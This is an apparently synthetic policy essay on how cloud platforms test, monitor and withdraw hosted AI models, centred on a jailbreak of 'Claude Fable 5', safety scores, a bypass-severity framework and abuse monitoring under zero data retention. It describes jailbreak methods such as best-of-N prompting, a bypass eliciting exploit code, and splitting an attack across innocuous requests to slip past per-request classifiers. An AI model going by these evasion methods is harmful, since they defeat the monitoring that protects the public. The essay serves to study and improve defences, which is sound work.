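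Microsoft is frank about the limits of these measures. It writes in *grok-4.3* that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks", and that Grok may produce kinds of harm that its filter does not cover. It repeats the first warning verbatim in *grok-4-20-reasoning*, the card for a model it has fully released. Its marketing is gentler than its model cards. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* card reports that the company found the model less safe, but the launch announcement, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026), says only that the model "may demonstrate increased risks in safety testing".

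The Grok listings are good evidence that a platform can judge a model it did not train. Microsoft found a consistent weakness in several versions and published it on the product's own page, which few sellers would do. But it found only that Grok was less safe than other models, and a customer can't tell from that whether Grok could help someone build a weapon. The cards for Grok 4, 4.20 and 4.3 give no grade on the scale in Microsoft's framework, and the two later cards refer readers to xAI for how it handles the most important risks.

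One card, Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, does describe evaluations of what the model knows about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also claims that measures such as system prompts cut the success rate of attacks to "near-zero". The passage does not identify who ran the tests. Given what Microsoft found about Grok 4.1 Fast, a customer would be wise to ask before relying on that claim.

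### Safety scores

Microsoft publishes safety scores for Grok on the model card's benchmark tab and in a "tradeoff chart" that lets customers compare models. Microsoft says the scores show that attempts to bypass safeguards succeed significantly more often on Grok 4.20 and 4.3 than on other models.

Testers produce a score of this kind by sending each model a set of prompts that try to draw out forbidden answers and counting how often they succeed. An insurer can use the score to compare two chatbots fairly, since both face the same prompts. The score alone is a poor guide to severe risk, because it measures how readily a model answers, not how useful its answers are. A weak model that gave useless instructions for making a nerve agent would score badly, while a much stronger model that refused would score well but be far more dangerous once somebody found a new way around its refusals.

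Microsoft also tells customers to test every model themselves, including the ones it has evaluated, and sells a tool for this. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o writes hostile prompts and sends them to the customer's application. Another grades the answers for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, copyrighted text and successful bypasses. The tool then calculates a defect rate, the percentage of answers that exceed a chosen level of severity.

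The grading is imperfect. Microsoft compared the automated grades with those of human reviewers on a scale from 0 to 7, using samples that included 500 short English texts. It measured agreement at three levels of strictness, the loosest of which counted grades up to two points apart as a match. The grades matched often for sexual content and self-harm, but less often for violence and hate. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the guidelines for people and those for machines. Microsoft warns that the tool may label severely violent content as "low".

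The tool would help the insurer find out whether its claims assistant might insult a customer. It was not built to determine whether a model's instructions for a cyberattack would work, which takes an expert or an actual attempt. A customer planning a cyberattack would also have no reason to tell Microsoft whether the instructions worked.

### What testers can learn without the developer

Anyone with ordinary access to a model can show that it is dangerous if they can draw out a harmful answer and an expert confirms that it would work. Showing that it is safe is much harder. If a tester makes 1,000 attempts and all of them fail, the usual statistical estimate is that the true success rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who also made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997^1000).

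Even this calculation is too favorable to the tester, because it assumes that attackers use the tester's methods, when real attackers invent new ones. A refusal also does not show what the model could otherwise produce, so failed attempts reveal little about what would happen after a successful bypass.

A tester who has the weights can do much better. They can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and then question it directly, as Microsoft's framework allows in deeper assessments of the company's own models. A platform can do this to an open-weight model such as R1 without the developer's help. Open-weight models are therefore the ones a platform can investigate most thoroughly, though their developers may have tested them least. Microsoft could have graded R1 on its own scale, but it would still have needed specialists, time, and probably a comparison with what people can do without the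 model.

Testing a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. Microsoft runs Grok on its own servers, but would presumably need xAI's permission to retrain it for a test. Anthropic runs the Claude models offered in Foundry, so Microsoft would have to ask Anthropic for a version without safeguards or for the results of Anthropic's own tests. A platform that wants to finish testing by launch day also needs the model before its release, and only the developer can provide it.

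Platforms can get this kind of cooperation from developers. In 2024 Microsoft's review covered "every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service", according to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). A platform can review a model and still offer it on the day of its release only if it has early access. xAI also worked with Microsoft for a month before Grok 4 reached all customers. A developer that wants to sell to Microsoft's business customers has good reason to agree to tests, as long as Microsoft is willing to wait for them.

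### Refusing a model on launch day

A platform loses money by waiting to list a model. Warren wrote that Microsoft was keen to be seen as the host of everyone's AI models, and that xAI wanted to reach Microsoft's business customers. R1 was listed when demand for it was at its height, and Grok 3 in time for a conference. If a developer's owner is already due to appear in a speech by the platform's chief executive, a tester who finds a problem the week before will struggle to stop the launch.

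Microsoft's delay in listing Grok 4 shows that it can hold a model back. But the delay followed a public scandal, which made it easier to justify to colleagues and probably to xAI, and Microsoft had many other models to offer customers. Refusing a new flagship model from OpenAI would be far more expensive. Microsoft also eventually listed Grok 4, and then listed later versions despite its own unfavourable findings.

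Microsoft could defend those decisions. The problems it reported were mainly hateful, sexual and violent content and weak resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. Business customers can manage much of this with filters and supervision, and a clear warning lets them choose another model. Withdrawing every model that did worse than its rivals would also make no sense, since some model will always rank last.

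Warning customers is a poor defence against severe risks. A notice that a model gives unusually good advice on building weapons would protect nobody, and might attract people who want to build them. When the likely victims are not part of the sale, a platform has to be ready to refuse to list the model, or to sell it only to customers it has checked.

Microsoft would find it easier to refuse a model if it decided in advance what test result would stop a listing, before anyone knew which developer it would affect or how much the delay would cost. Its framework already does something similar for the models it trains. Microsoft could also require early access and a minimum testing period in its contracts with developers, and announce a launch date only when the tests were finished. If a developer refused early access, Microsoft could still begin with a small group of known customers, as it did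 with Grok 4, and keep testing while they used the model. It would lose some early sales to competitors, including Amazon, unless they adopted the same rule.

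## Who acts when a hosted model proves unsafe after launch

Tests before launch cannot find every flaw, because people keep inventing new ways around a model's safeguards. When a flaw turns up after launch, someone has to judge how serious it is and decide whether to fix the model, withdraw it or leave it alone. In June 2026, Amazon, Anthropic and the US government all took part in that decision about Claude Fable 5, which customers could buy on both Bedrock and Foundry.

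### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and relied on classifiers and other safeguards to block use of its hacking abilities.

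Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. None found a universal bypass, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

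According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Drawing on several press reports, Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's spokesperson told Fortune only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

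At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received an export control order from the government. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Nolan, the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

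The identity checks that governments have considered for cloud customers would have helped Anthropic very little here. If the insurer from the earlier examples had built its claims tool on Fable 5, a platform could have confirmed who owned the insurer. But the order also applied to any clerk at the insurer who was a foreign national, and no platform collects the passports of its customers' staff.

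### Two accounts of the same flaw

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X that weekend. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) quotes him saying that "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had been testing Fable 5 and reported a bypass. The administration asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that "Dario refused" and that the administration reluctantly issued the order. Unnamed senior officials told Politico that they had first spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them.

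Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over that, and argued that the same standard would stop almost every new release by leading developers.

Anthropic later supported this with tests of other models. It said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, and that every model it tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

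In both accounts, Amodei heard about the flaw, argued that it was minor, and did not withdraw the model until he was ordered to. They differ over whether he was right to call it minor. Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the flaws listed in Amazon's report, since a criminal gains nothing from Fable 5 if an older model does the same job. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because a prompt that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, and the ability to find hard flaws is what makes its underlying model dangerous.

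Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and its explanation is plausible. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger than ever for Fable 5. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers elicited behaviour within that margin, not the behaviour the classifiers are meant to stop. Outsiders would need Amazon's report to check this. The technology site Techzine agreed in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the bypass was minor at most, but admitted that it knew few of the specifics.

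The government may also have had information it did not publish. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. That would help explain the hurry, but Semafor could not say what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

### The repair

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government and Amazon on the flaw. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

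Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary is fair, it is hard to see why the first version justified a worldwide shutdown, unless the officials who ordered it were relying on other information or had not yet asked CAISI.

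Amodei stayed out of the talks to reduce friction with the administration, which he had publicly clashed with, and two colleagues led them instead, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was to return to the cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

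Only Anthropic could have made this repair so quickly and for every seller at once, which is the best argument for leaving safety duties with the developer. But it didn't begin until an outsider had found the flaw and a government had taken the model off the market. Anthropic says it moved quickly, so it might have fixed the flaw anyway, but its first public response was to defend keeping the model on sale.

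### What Amazon could have done alone

Amazon's safety framework did not cover this case because it applies only to models that Amazon developed. Had Amazon applied it to Fable 5 anyway, the result would have depended on whether it assessed the reported findings or the model without its safeguards. The framework's cyber threshold counts only help beyond what existing tools provide, so on Anthropic's evidence the reported findings fall short of it. But without its safeguards Fable 5 is essentially Mythos 5, which probably does cross the threshold. Amazon would then have had to decide whether one narrow bypass made the safeguards inadequate. Microsoft's rule of reassessing its own models when their risk materially changes would be more useful here, since a serious bypass should count as a material change.

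Amazon runs Bedrock's servers, so it could have stopped Fable 5 there without Anthropic's help, though it is less clear whether its contract with Anthropic would have allowed this. Neither Anthropic's timeline nor Nolan's account mentions Amazon suspending the model before the order. If Amazon thought the flaw was grave enough for its chief executive to alert the Treasury Secretary, as reported, it is odd that it apparently kept selling the model. There is no such inconsistency if Amazon was only answering a question from the government, but it has not said which was the case.

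If Amazon had suspended Fable 5 on Bedrock, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Foundry would still have sold it. An attacker who had learned the technique could have switched to one of them within minutes, and Amazon would have lost customers to its competitors. A platform acting alone can protect the public much better when it is the model's main seller.

The government's order took the model off every service at once because it bound the developer, Anthropic. Anthropic operates Fable 5 on Foundry and could switch it off there itself. It has no access to the copy that AWS holds for Bedrock, so AWS presumably switched that one off. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that governments should work mainly through platforms, at least when the developer keeps the weights private and obeys American orders. For an open-weight Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7, officials would still have had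 to go to the platforms.

AWS came closer to accepting a duty for hosted models in a post announcing Fable 5's return to Bedrock than Amazon does in its framework. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote that when AWS releases models it considers its responsibilities "to the Internet and society as a whole" as well as to customers. She said that Amazon's red team had helped Anthropic improve the safeguards, and that companies must deal properly with problems found after release. She did not mention Amazon's talks with the government or say what would lead AWS to suspend a model on its own.

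### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon earned money when customers used Fable 5 on Bedrock, and it was Anthropic's largest investor. It also sold its own Nova models to similar business customers and supplied cloud services to the government it warned. Amazon was a customer too, since AWS had used an earlier Mythos model to look for flaws in its own critical code.

Amazon had conflicting interests. As Anthropic's host and investor, it stood to lose from a shutdown, but as a rival developer it might gain from one, and as a large government supplier it had reason to be helpful when officials called. IBTimes UK noted that critics were quick to say Jassy had in effect triggered a ban on a product in which his company had a large stake. That stake makes simple self-interest an unlikely motive. It is at least as likely that the researchers found a flaw and the company reported it. Anthropic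 did not publicly accuse Amazon of bad faith.

The conflict of interest still matters, because in the next case a platform that has invested in a developer could withhold a serious finding without anyone outside knowing. Microsoft, with its ties to OpenAI, is in much the same position. Sending significant findings to an independent tester would make them harder to conceal. CAISI filled that role for Fable 5, though as far as published accounts show, it did so only after the order.

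### Whom to tell first

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a repair before telling anyone else. The maker can fix it, and each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. The Miami Herald reported, without giving a source, that Amazon went to the Commerce Department and not to Anthropic. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not settle whether this is true. It said that Anthropic had reviewed a report that it "believe[d]" to be the basis of the order, which suggests that nobody had officially told it what the basis was.

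Amazon and Anthropic had a private channel available through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety to which both belong. Amazon joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that member companies had shared vulnerabilities and collections of bypasses with one another.

There are good reasons to tell a government as well. The developer may dismiss the finding, as Sacks says Anthropic did, and the government may know that somebody is already exploiting the flaw. A host that finds a severe flaw should tell the developer and the government at the same time. If the flaw is minor, the host should normally tell the developer first, and the government only if the developer does nothing. Amazon would have needed a way to decide whether the flaw it found was severe or minor.

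The government also needs a better way to receive such reports. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommended that the government collect reports of new bypasses in one place, assess their severity, and match its response to the danger (CNAS, 2026). The think tank also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet model providers every month. Anthropic had asked for something similar on the day of the order. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

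The June order had few of these qualities. Officials had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that this was connected to the shutdown. Dean Ball, who briefly worked for the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order singled out Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. A published standard for severity would have made that easier to judge. The lack of one also makes reporting riskier for platforms, because a company that reports a small flaw cannot predict whether officials will ask for a repair or shut down one of its best-selling products.

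### A score for bypasses

Anthropic proposed a standard for scoring bypasses when it announced Fable 5's return, and said it was drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors would score each bypass on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it.

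In a more detailed draft, Anthropic described how the scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. A bypass that gives no gain over existing tools is rated level 0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if the flaw has no quick remedy, but may not lower it.

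The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have scored highly. The same bypass would score 0 today because every vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report would also get a 0. An official who believed the technique could uncover harder flaws would give the report a higher score. They would still have disagreed under this method, but testers could have checked who was right by trying the technique on harder software and comparing the results with other models'.

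The Forum has since taken up the idea. In November 2026 it published Version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* called strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though it could not confirm a link. Anthropic and Microsoft were among the Forum's founders. The new version grades four factors from 0 to 3:

| Factor (Anthropic's name in July) | A grade of 0 | A grade of 3 |
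|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (same) | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable in attacks as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope (breadth) | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment (ease of weaponization) | Needs a skilled person to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
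| Ease of discovery (discoverability) | Needs a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum has asked for comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test the framework against different bypasses.

Because bypasses are graded against existing tools, a bypass of the same model will score lower each year as freely available models get better at hacking, even if the damage an attacker could do with it has not changed. The comparison is right for deciding whether withdrawing one model would help, since attackers could use another, but it is a poor measure of the danger to the public. The Forum warns that a 0 does not mean a bypass is harmless. The score also covers only hacking, so it could not be used to grade a bypass that drew out advice on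 biological weapons.

Who scores a bypass also matters. Techzine complained that Anthropic was bidding to write rules for the whole industry. Moving the work to the Forum spreads the authorship, but only among companies that sell models. Developers will tend to score bypasses of their own models low and are tempted to score those of rivals' models high, so an outside body would have to settle disputes.

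For a platform, the larger omission is guidance on what to do with a score. Anthropic committed to begin deploying initial fixes immediately after confirming a bypass of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids. It also created a team to watch for reports around the clock and promised to tell the government about significant bypasses. That promise does not mention the cloud companies that sell Claude. Microsoft and Amazon could fill the gap by publishing a response for each level. For example, they could tell the developer about a low score, restrict new customers at a higher one, and suspend the model at the highest until somebody has tested a repair.

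### Later bypasses

OpenAI soon faced the same problem as Anthropic. It chose a staggered release of its GPT-5.6 models over a full public one, apparently because of what had happened to Fable 5, according to Techzine. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* later described a universal bypass that got the strongest of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks. By the logic of the score, this bypass is more worrying than Amazon's finding, which Anthropic considered narrow.

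The gap between developers may matter more than any single bypass. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes testers running the same attacks, under the same conditions, against four leading models. They found hundreds of reliable bypasses in the two weakest, covering weapons of mass destruction and explosives as well as hacking, and none in the two strongest. An administration official told Axios in June that no other model on the market posed the same risk as Mythos, because none had reached its level of ability. A somewhat less capable model with weak safeguards might therefore have far more bypasses than Fable 5 without prompting any order.

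Platforms are well placed to notice safety problems in the models they host, because they sell competing models side by side. Microsoft already publishes safety scores, and it could add to them by running the same set of attacks on every leading model in Foundry each time a developer updates one and having experts grade the answers. It would have to test Claude through Anthropic's servers, as any customer does, but Amazon's researchers also found their bypass by prompting the model.

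## Whether a platform can detect misuse when customers' data is not kept

Testing models side by side would show a platform which ones have weak safeguards. To find the customers who exploit those weaknesses, it has to watch how people use the models, a practice the industry calls abuse monitoring. Many business customers would rather not be watched, so they ask for zero data retention, under which the provider discards each prompt and answer once the request is complete. Most have ordinary reasons, such as a law firm's duty to limit who sees its clients' documents.

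### From a flagged request to a closed account

Microsoft has described how it monitors the OpenAI models on Azure. Suppose a thief steals the key that gives the insurer's claims tool access to a GPT model, and uses it to produce material that Microsoft forbids. A classifier checks each prompt and answer for several kinds of harmful content and rates its severity. Other software scores the account over time, based on how often the classifier finds harmful content, how severe it is, and whether the customer seems to be producing it on purpose. Repeated attempts to get past the safeguards raise the score.

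If the pattern looks abusive, another AI model may check a sample of the text, followed by a Microsoft employee if necessary. The employee needs a manager's approval and must use a specially secured computer. If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. In this example, the insurer might learn from the email that somebody has stolen its key. Microsoft may suspend or close the account if the customer does nothing, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening.

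The review matters because honest customers far outnumber abusive ones. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to criminals, and its software flags 99% of the criminals but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 criminals and about 10,000 honest customers. Unless a person or a program then examines the text, the platform must either suspend thousands of honest customers or let most of the criminals continue.

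Zero data retention removes some of these steps and weakens others:

| Step | What the platform needs | Under zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on each request | The text as it passes | Still works |
| Storage | A copy of the text | Gone |
| Pattern analysis | Stored text, or the classifier's scores | Works only on scores and counts, if the platform keeps them |
| Human review | Stored text | Gone, unless the customer supplies the text |
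| Warning | A finding it can trust | Possible, on weaker evidence |
| Suspension | A finding it can defend | Possible, on weaker evidence |

### An attack in six requests

Now suppose the thief is more careful, and wants to break into a chain of dental clinics, copy its records and demand money. The thief first asks what a server's greeting message reveals about the software it runs, and next asks for a summary of a published flaw in that software. The third request is for a script that tries old passwords on a login page, supposedly to find staff who have reused them. The fourth is for a script that backs up the largest databases on a network, and the fifth is for advice on uploading big files without slowing down the office's internet connection. The last is for a firm letter demanding payment by Friday.

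IT departments and accounts offices make requests like these every day. If a classifier scores each one from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 70, the password script might score 40 and the letter 5. The classifier would flag none of the six requests, and if it did, it would also block many honest customers. A system that could read all six together would have a good chance of identifying what the thief was doing.

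If the platform stores only flagged text, it therefore has nothing from this attack. If it stores everything for 30 days, it has all six requests, unless the thief sends one a week. The sixth would then arrive 35 days after the first, which the platform would already have deleted. If the thief uses six stolen accounts, the platform would also have to compare text from different customers.

Some attacks that span many requests are easier to catch. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^300). But hundreds of refusals for a single account in an hour are suspicious whatever the prompts were about,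 so a platform could spot the attack by counting refusals, without storing any text. The case for storing text is much stronger for attacks like the one on the clinics, and for the espionage and extortion campaigns that Anthropic also mentions.

OpenAI agrees that such attacks are a problem, though it promises to keep offering customers zero data retention. It wrote in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers look at each interaction individually, and that some serious risks may be visible only across several. This admission is fairly persuasive because OpenAI had a commercial reason to claim that its existing checks were enough.

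### Microsoft's exemption

Customers who don't want Microsoft to store their text and have people read it, or who have no right to allow this, can apply for an exemption called modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

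Microsoft's employees do not read flagged text from exempt customers, and Microsoft warns that "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate" as a result. The classifier can still score each request, so Microsoft mainly loses the ability to have employees check the requests it flags. Microsoft tells these customers to be ready to answer its warnings to avoid a service interruption.

Microsoft is sensible to restrict the exemption to customers it knows, because a front company set up to commit crimes would struggle to qualify. The restriction does much less to stop account thieves, because a thief who takes over an exempt account also gets its exemption. Storm-2139, the group Microsoft took to court, worked through the accounts of genuine customers. Microsoft could ask exempt customers to review flagged text themselves, roughly as Anthropic later arranged for its own most capable models.

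### Bedrock before and after Fable 5

Until June 2026, customers could use Claude on Bedrock without AWS storing what they submitted, apart from suspected images of child sexual abuse. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it classed the model as a "Covered Model", its term for a model whose abilities call for extra safeguards. The basic rule in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, on every platform, is that prompts to such models and their answers must be kept for at least 30 days so that automated systems can analyse them.

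On Bedrock, customers had to accept a setting called "provider_data_share" before they could use Claude Fable 5. It let AWS retain their text and share it with Anthropic. AWS told them that once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Customers who had not opted in got an error message. Fuentes, an AWS employee, explained in *How to Fix Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Error on Amazon Bedrock* how to change the setting through code, since AWS's web console had no button for it. Fuentes had to make the change in two places before the model would run.

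The model was on sale for only three days before the government's order took it off the market. AWS had replaced the setting with "aws_review" by September, when it launched Fable 5.1. Under the new setting, AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and reviews it itself. AWS now calls the earlier setting "legacy" and does not share text with developers even if a customer still has it on.

The settings permit retention but do not cause it for every model. If the insurer accepts review to use Fable 5, it keeps zero data retention for a second tool that runs on Claude Opus 4.8, because AWS stores nothing from that model whatever the customer allows. The insurer can also forbid its staff to choose any setting except zero retention, but Fable 5 will then not run. If the insurer lets AWS process requests in several regions, AWS stores the retained text in the region that handled each request, which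 could matter to a European company.

For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, except a few open-weight ones, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. If the thief in the clinics example used a model covered by this rule, AWS would have no text from the six requests, because the classifier flagged none of them, whereas it would have the text of all six if the thief used Fable 5.

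AWS says most models on Bedrock do not currently require human review, so how closely it monitors a model depends partly on what the developer asks for. DeepSeek seems much less likely than Anthropic to ask for review. If platforms had duties of their own, AWS would have to set a minimum level of monitoring for every highly capable model, including those whose developers do not ask for it.

### Objections to keeping the text

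Besides the loss of Bedrock's neutrality, Securosis objected that the June arrangement made Anthropic a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data on behalf of another supplier. Customers would have to amend contracts, update their supplier lists and reconsider the legal basis for each use. Securosis also worried about the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad.

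It was also hard to tell where the text was. AWS said the text left its boundary, while Anthropic said text from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Securosis suggested both could be true if Anthropic's systems and reviewers read the text where AWS stored it. A customer could not easily explain that to its regulator.

Securosis was also angry about how AWS introduced the change. Security teams had no warning, and a single command could change the setting for a whole account. AWS told customers how to switch sharing on before it published instructions for blocking it across an organisation. Fuentes partly answers the worry about the single command, because changing the setting requires a specific permission that keys with minimal permissions lack. But a company that had handed out more powerful keys before it knew about the setting had good reason to complain.

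InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quoted a Reddit commenter whose organisation handles health data. The organisation's contract for handling patients' data was with AWS, so the commenter asked whether Anthropic would sign one too. A German commenter called the data-sharing requirement "a deal breaker for us".

Moving the review inside AWS answered most of the objections to sharing text with Anthropic, but not the one about the CLOUD Act, since AWS is also an American company. Storing the text also creates a risk no matter which company holds it. If a system kept every letter for 30 days instead of discarding it, a thief who broke in could take a month's worth rather than only the letters passing through at the time, and a court could order the company to hand over the stored letters.

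Microsoft seems to have had similar worries about its own data. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported on 11 June that the company had limited, but not banned, its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's retention rule. The article also reported that Anthropic could keep text it had flagged as breaking its policies for up to two years.

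At the time, Microsoft was selling Foundry customers a model, Fable 5, that its own lawyers had not yet cleared for general use by its staff. The lawyers were worried about Microsoft's secrets, and each customer has to make the same judgement about its own, so this is less hypocritical than it looks. But Microsoft may also keep and read samples of its customers' text by default, so it presumably objected more to who would hold its data, and for how long, than to being monitored.

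### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's case covers stolen credentials as well as criminals who split up their requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that requests from a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. A system with a record of what the insurer's claims tool normally does could detect that requests from its key had turned to password scripts. Anthropic also wants to catch agents that do something destructive without being told to, which a single step of a long task may not reveal.

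By default, nobody on Anthropic's staff can read the text that the company holds itself. A small group of approved reviewers may read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic says it has never trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

Anthropic warned that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. It also wrote that the rule could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. A company that accepts that risk probably believes in the policy, which is a reason to trust its motives but does not show how well the policy works.

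The choice of 30 days is less well supported. Anthropic finished an internal report in March on how changing its retention policies could improve its safeguards, and later began a large project on the subject. In public, it has argued only that detection requires storage for "a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security notes that this does not justify 30 days specifically, since three days of storage might be enough to catch a hasty attacker and even 30 would not catch a patient one.

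The rule also leaves out other Claude models, and Anthropic did not impose a similar requirement on its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. None of the six requests in the clinics example needs an exceptionally capable model, so the thief could use Opus. Anthropic's policy makes more sense for attacks that need Fable's stronger abilities, such as finding unpublished flaws.

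### Leaving the text with the customer

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is meant to keep the monitoring without giving Anthropic or the cloud company a lasting copy of customers' text. More than 100 customers, including large American banks, helped design it, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* reported that a public beta opened on 23 November.

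Suppose the insurer uses it with Fable 5.1 on Bedrock. The prompts and answers go into storage that the insurer owns, encrypted with the insurer's keys. AWS promptly deletes its temporary copies, but the insurer must keep the text for 30 days. According to Metz, AWS runs Anthropic software that occasionally scans the stored text, for 15 minutes at a time, for signs of sophisticated attacks.

If the software finds possible misuse, it creates a "Safety Case", a record that gives the type of harm and identifies the suspicious conversations but contains none of their text. Anthropic gets an alert but cannot read the conversations. The insurer's security staff look them up, decide what happened and report back to Anthropic. In the clinics example, the insurer could discover that somebody had used its key to plan a break-in, and it would have good reason to cancel the key at once.

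The design works best when the customer is a victim. If the customer's own managers were planning the attack, the detailed alert would go to the people responsible. Anthropic would still receive its own alert, and it says that its usage policy and enforcement systems continue to apply. But it would have to decide whether to suspend a paying customer without reading the conversations behind the alert. Limiting the system to eligible organisations should make this situation rare.

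The customer also has more work to do, because its security team now has to staff the queue of alerts, as Help Net Security observes. A large bank can add this to the duties of the people who already watch for insider fraud. A small firm may have nobody qualified to tell a break-in from a software test, and its alerts may go unread.

Anthropic says that the system allows monitoring across time and accounts. This is plausible within a single company's accounts. But if a thief sent six individually harmless requests, each with a key stolen from a different company, each company's storage would hold only one of them. Across companies, Anthropic could compare only data that leaves their storage, such as alerts and other data without text, and the requests might trigger no alerts. Keeping all the text in one place would give a better chance of catching the thief. Giving that up is a loss, though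 perhaps an acceptable one if regulated companies would otherwise refuse any monitoring.

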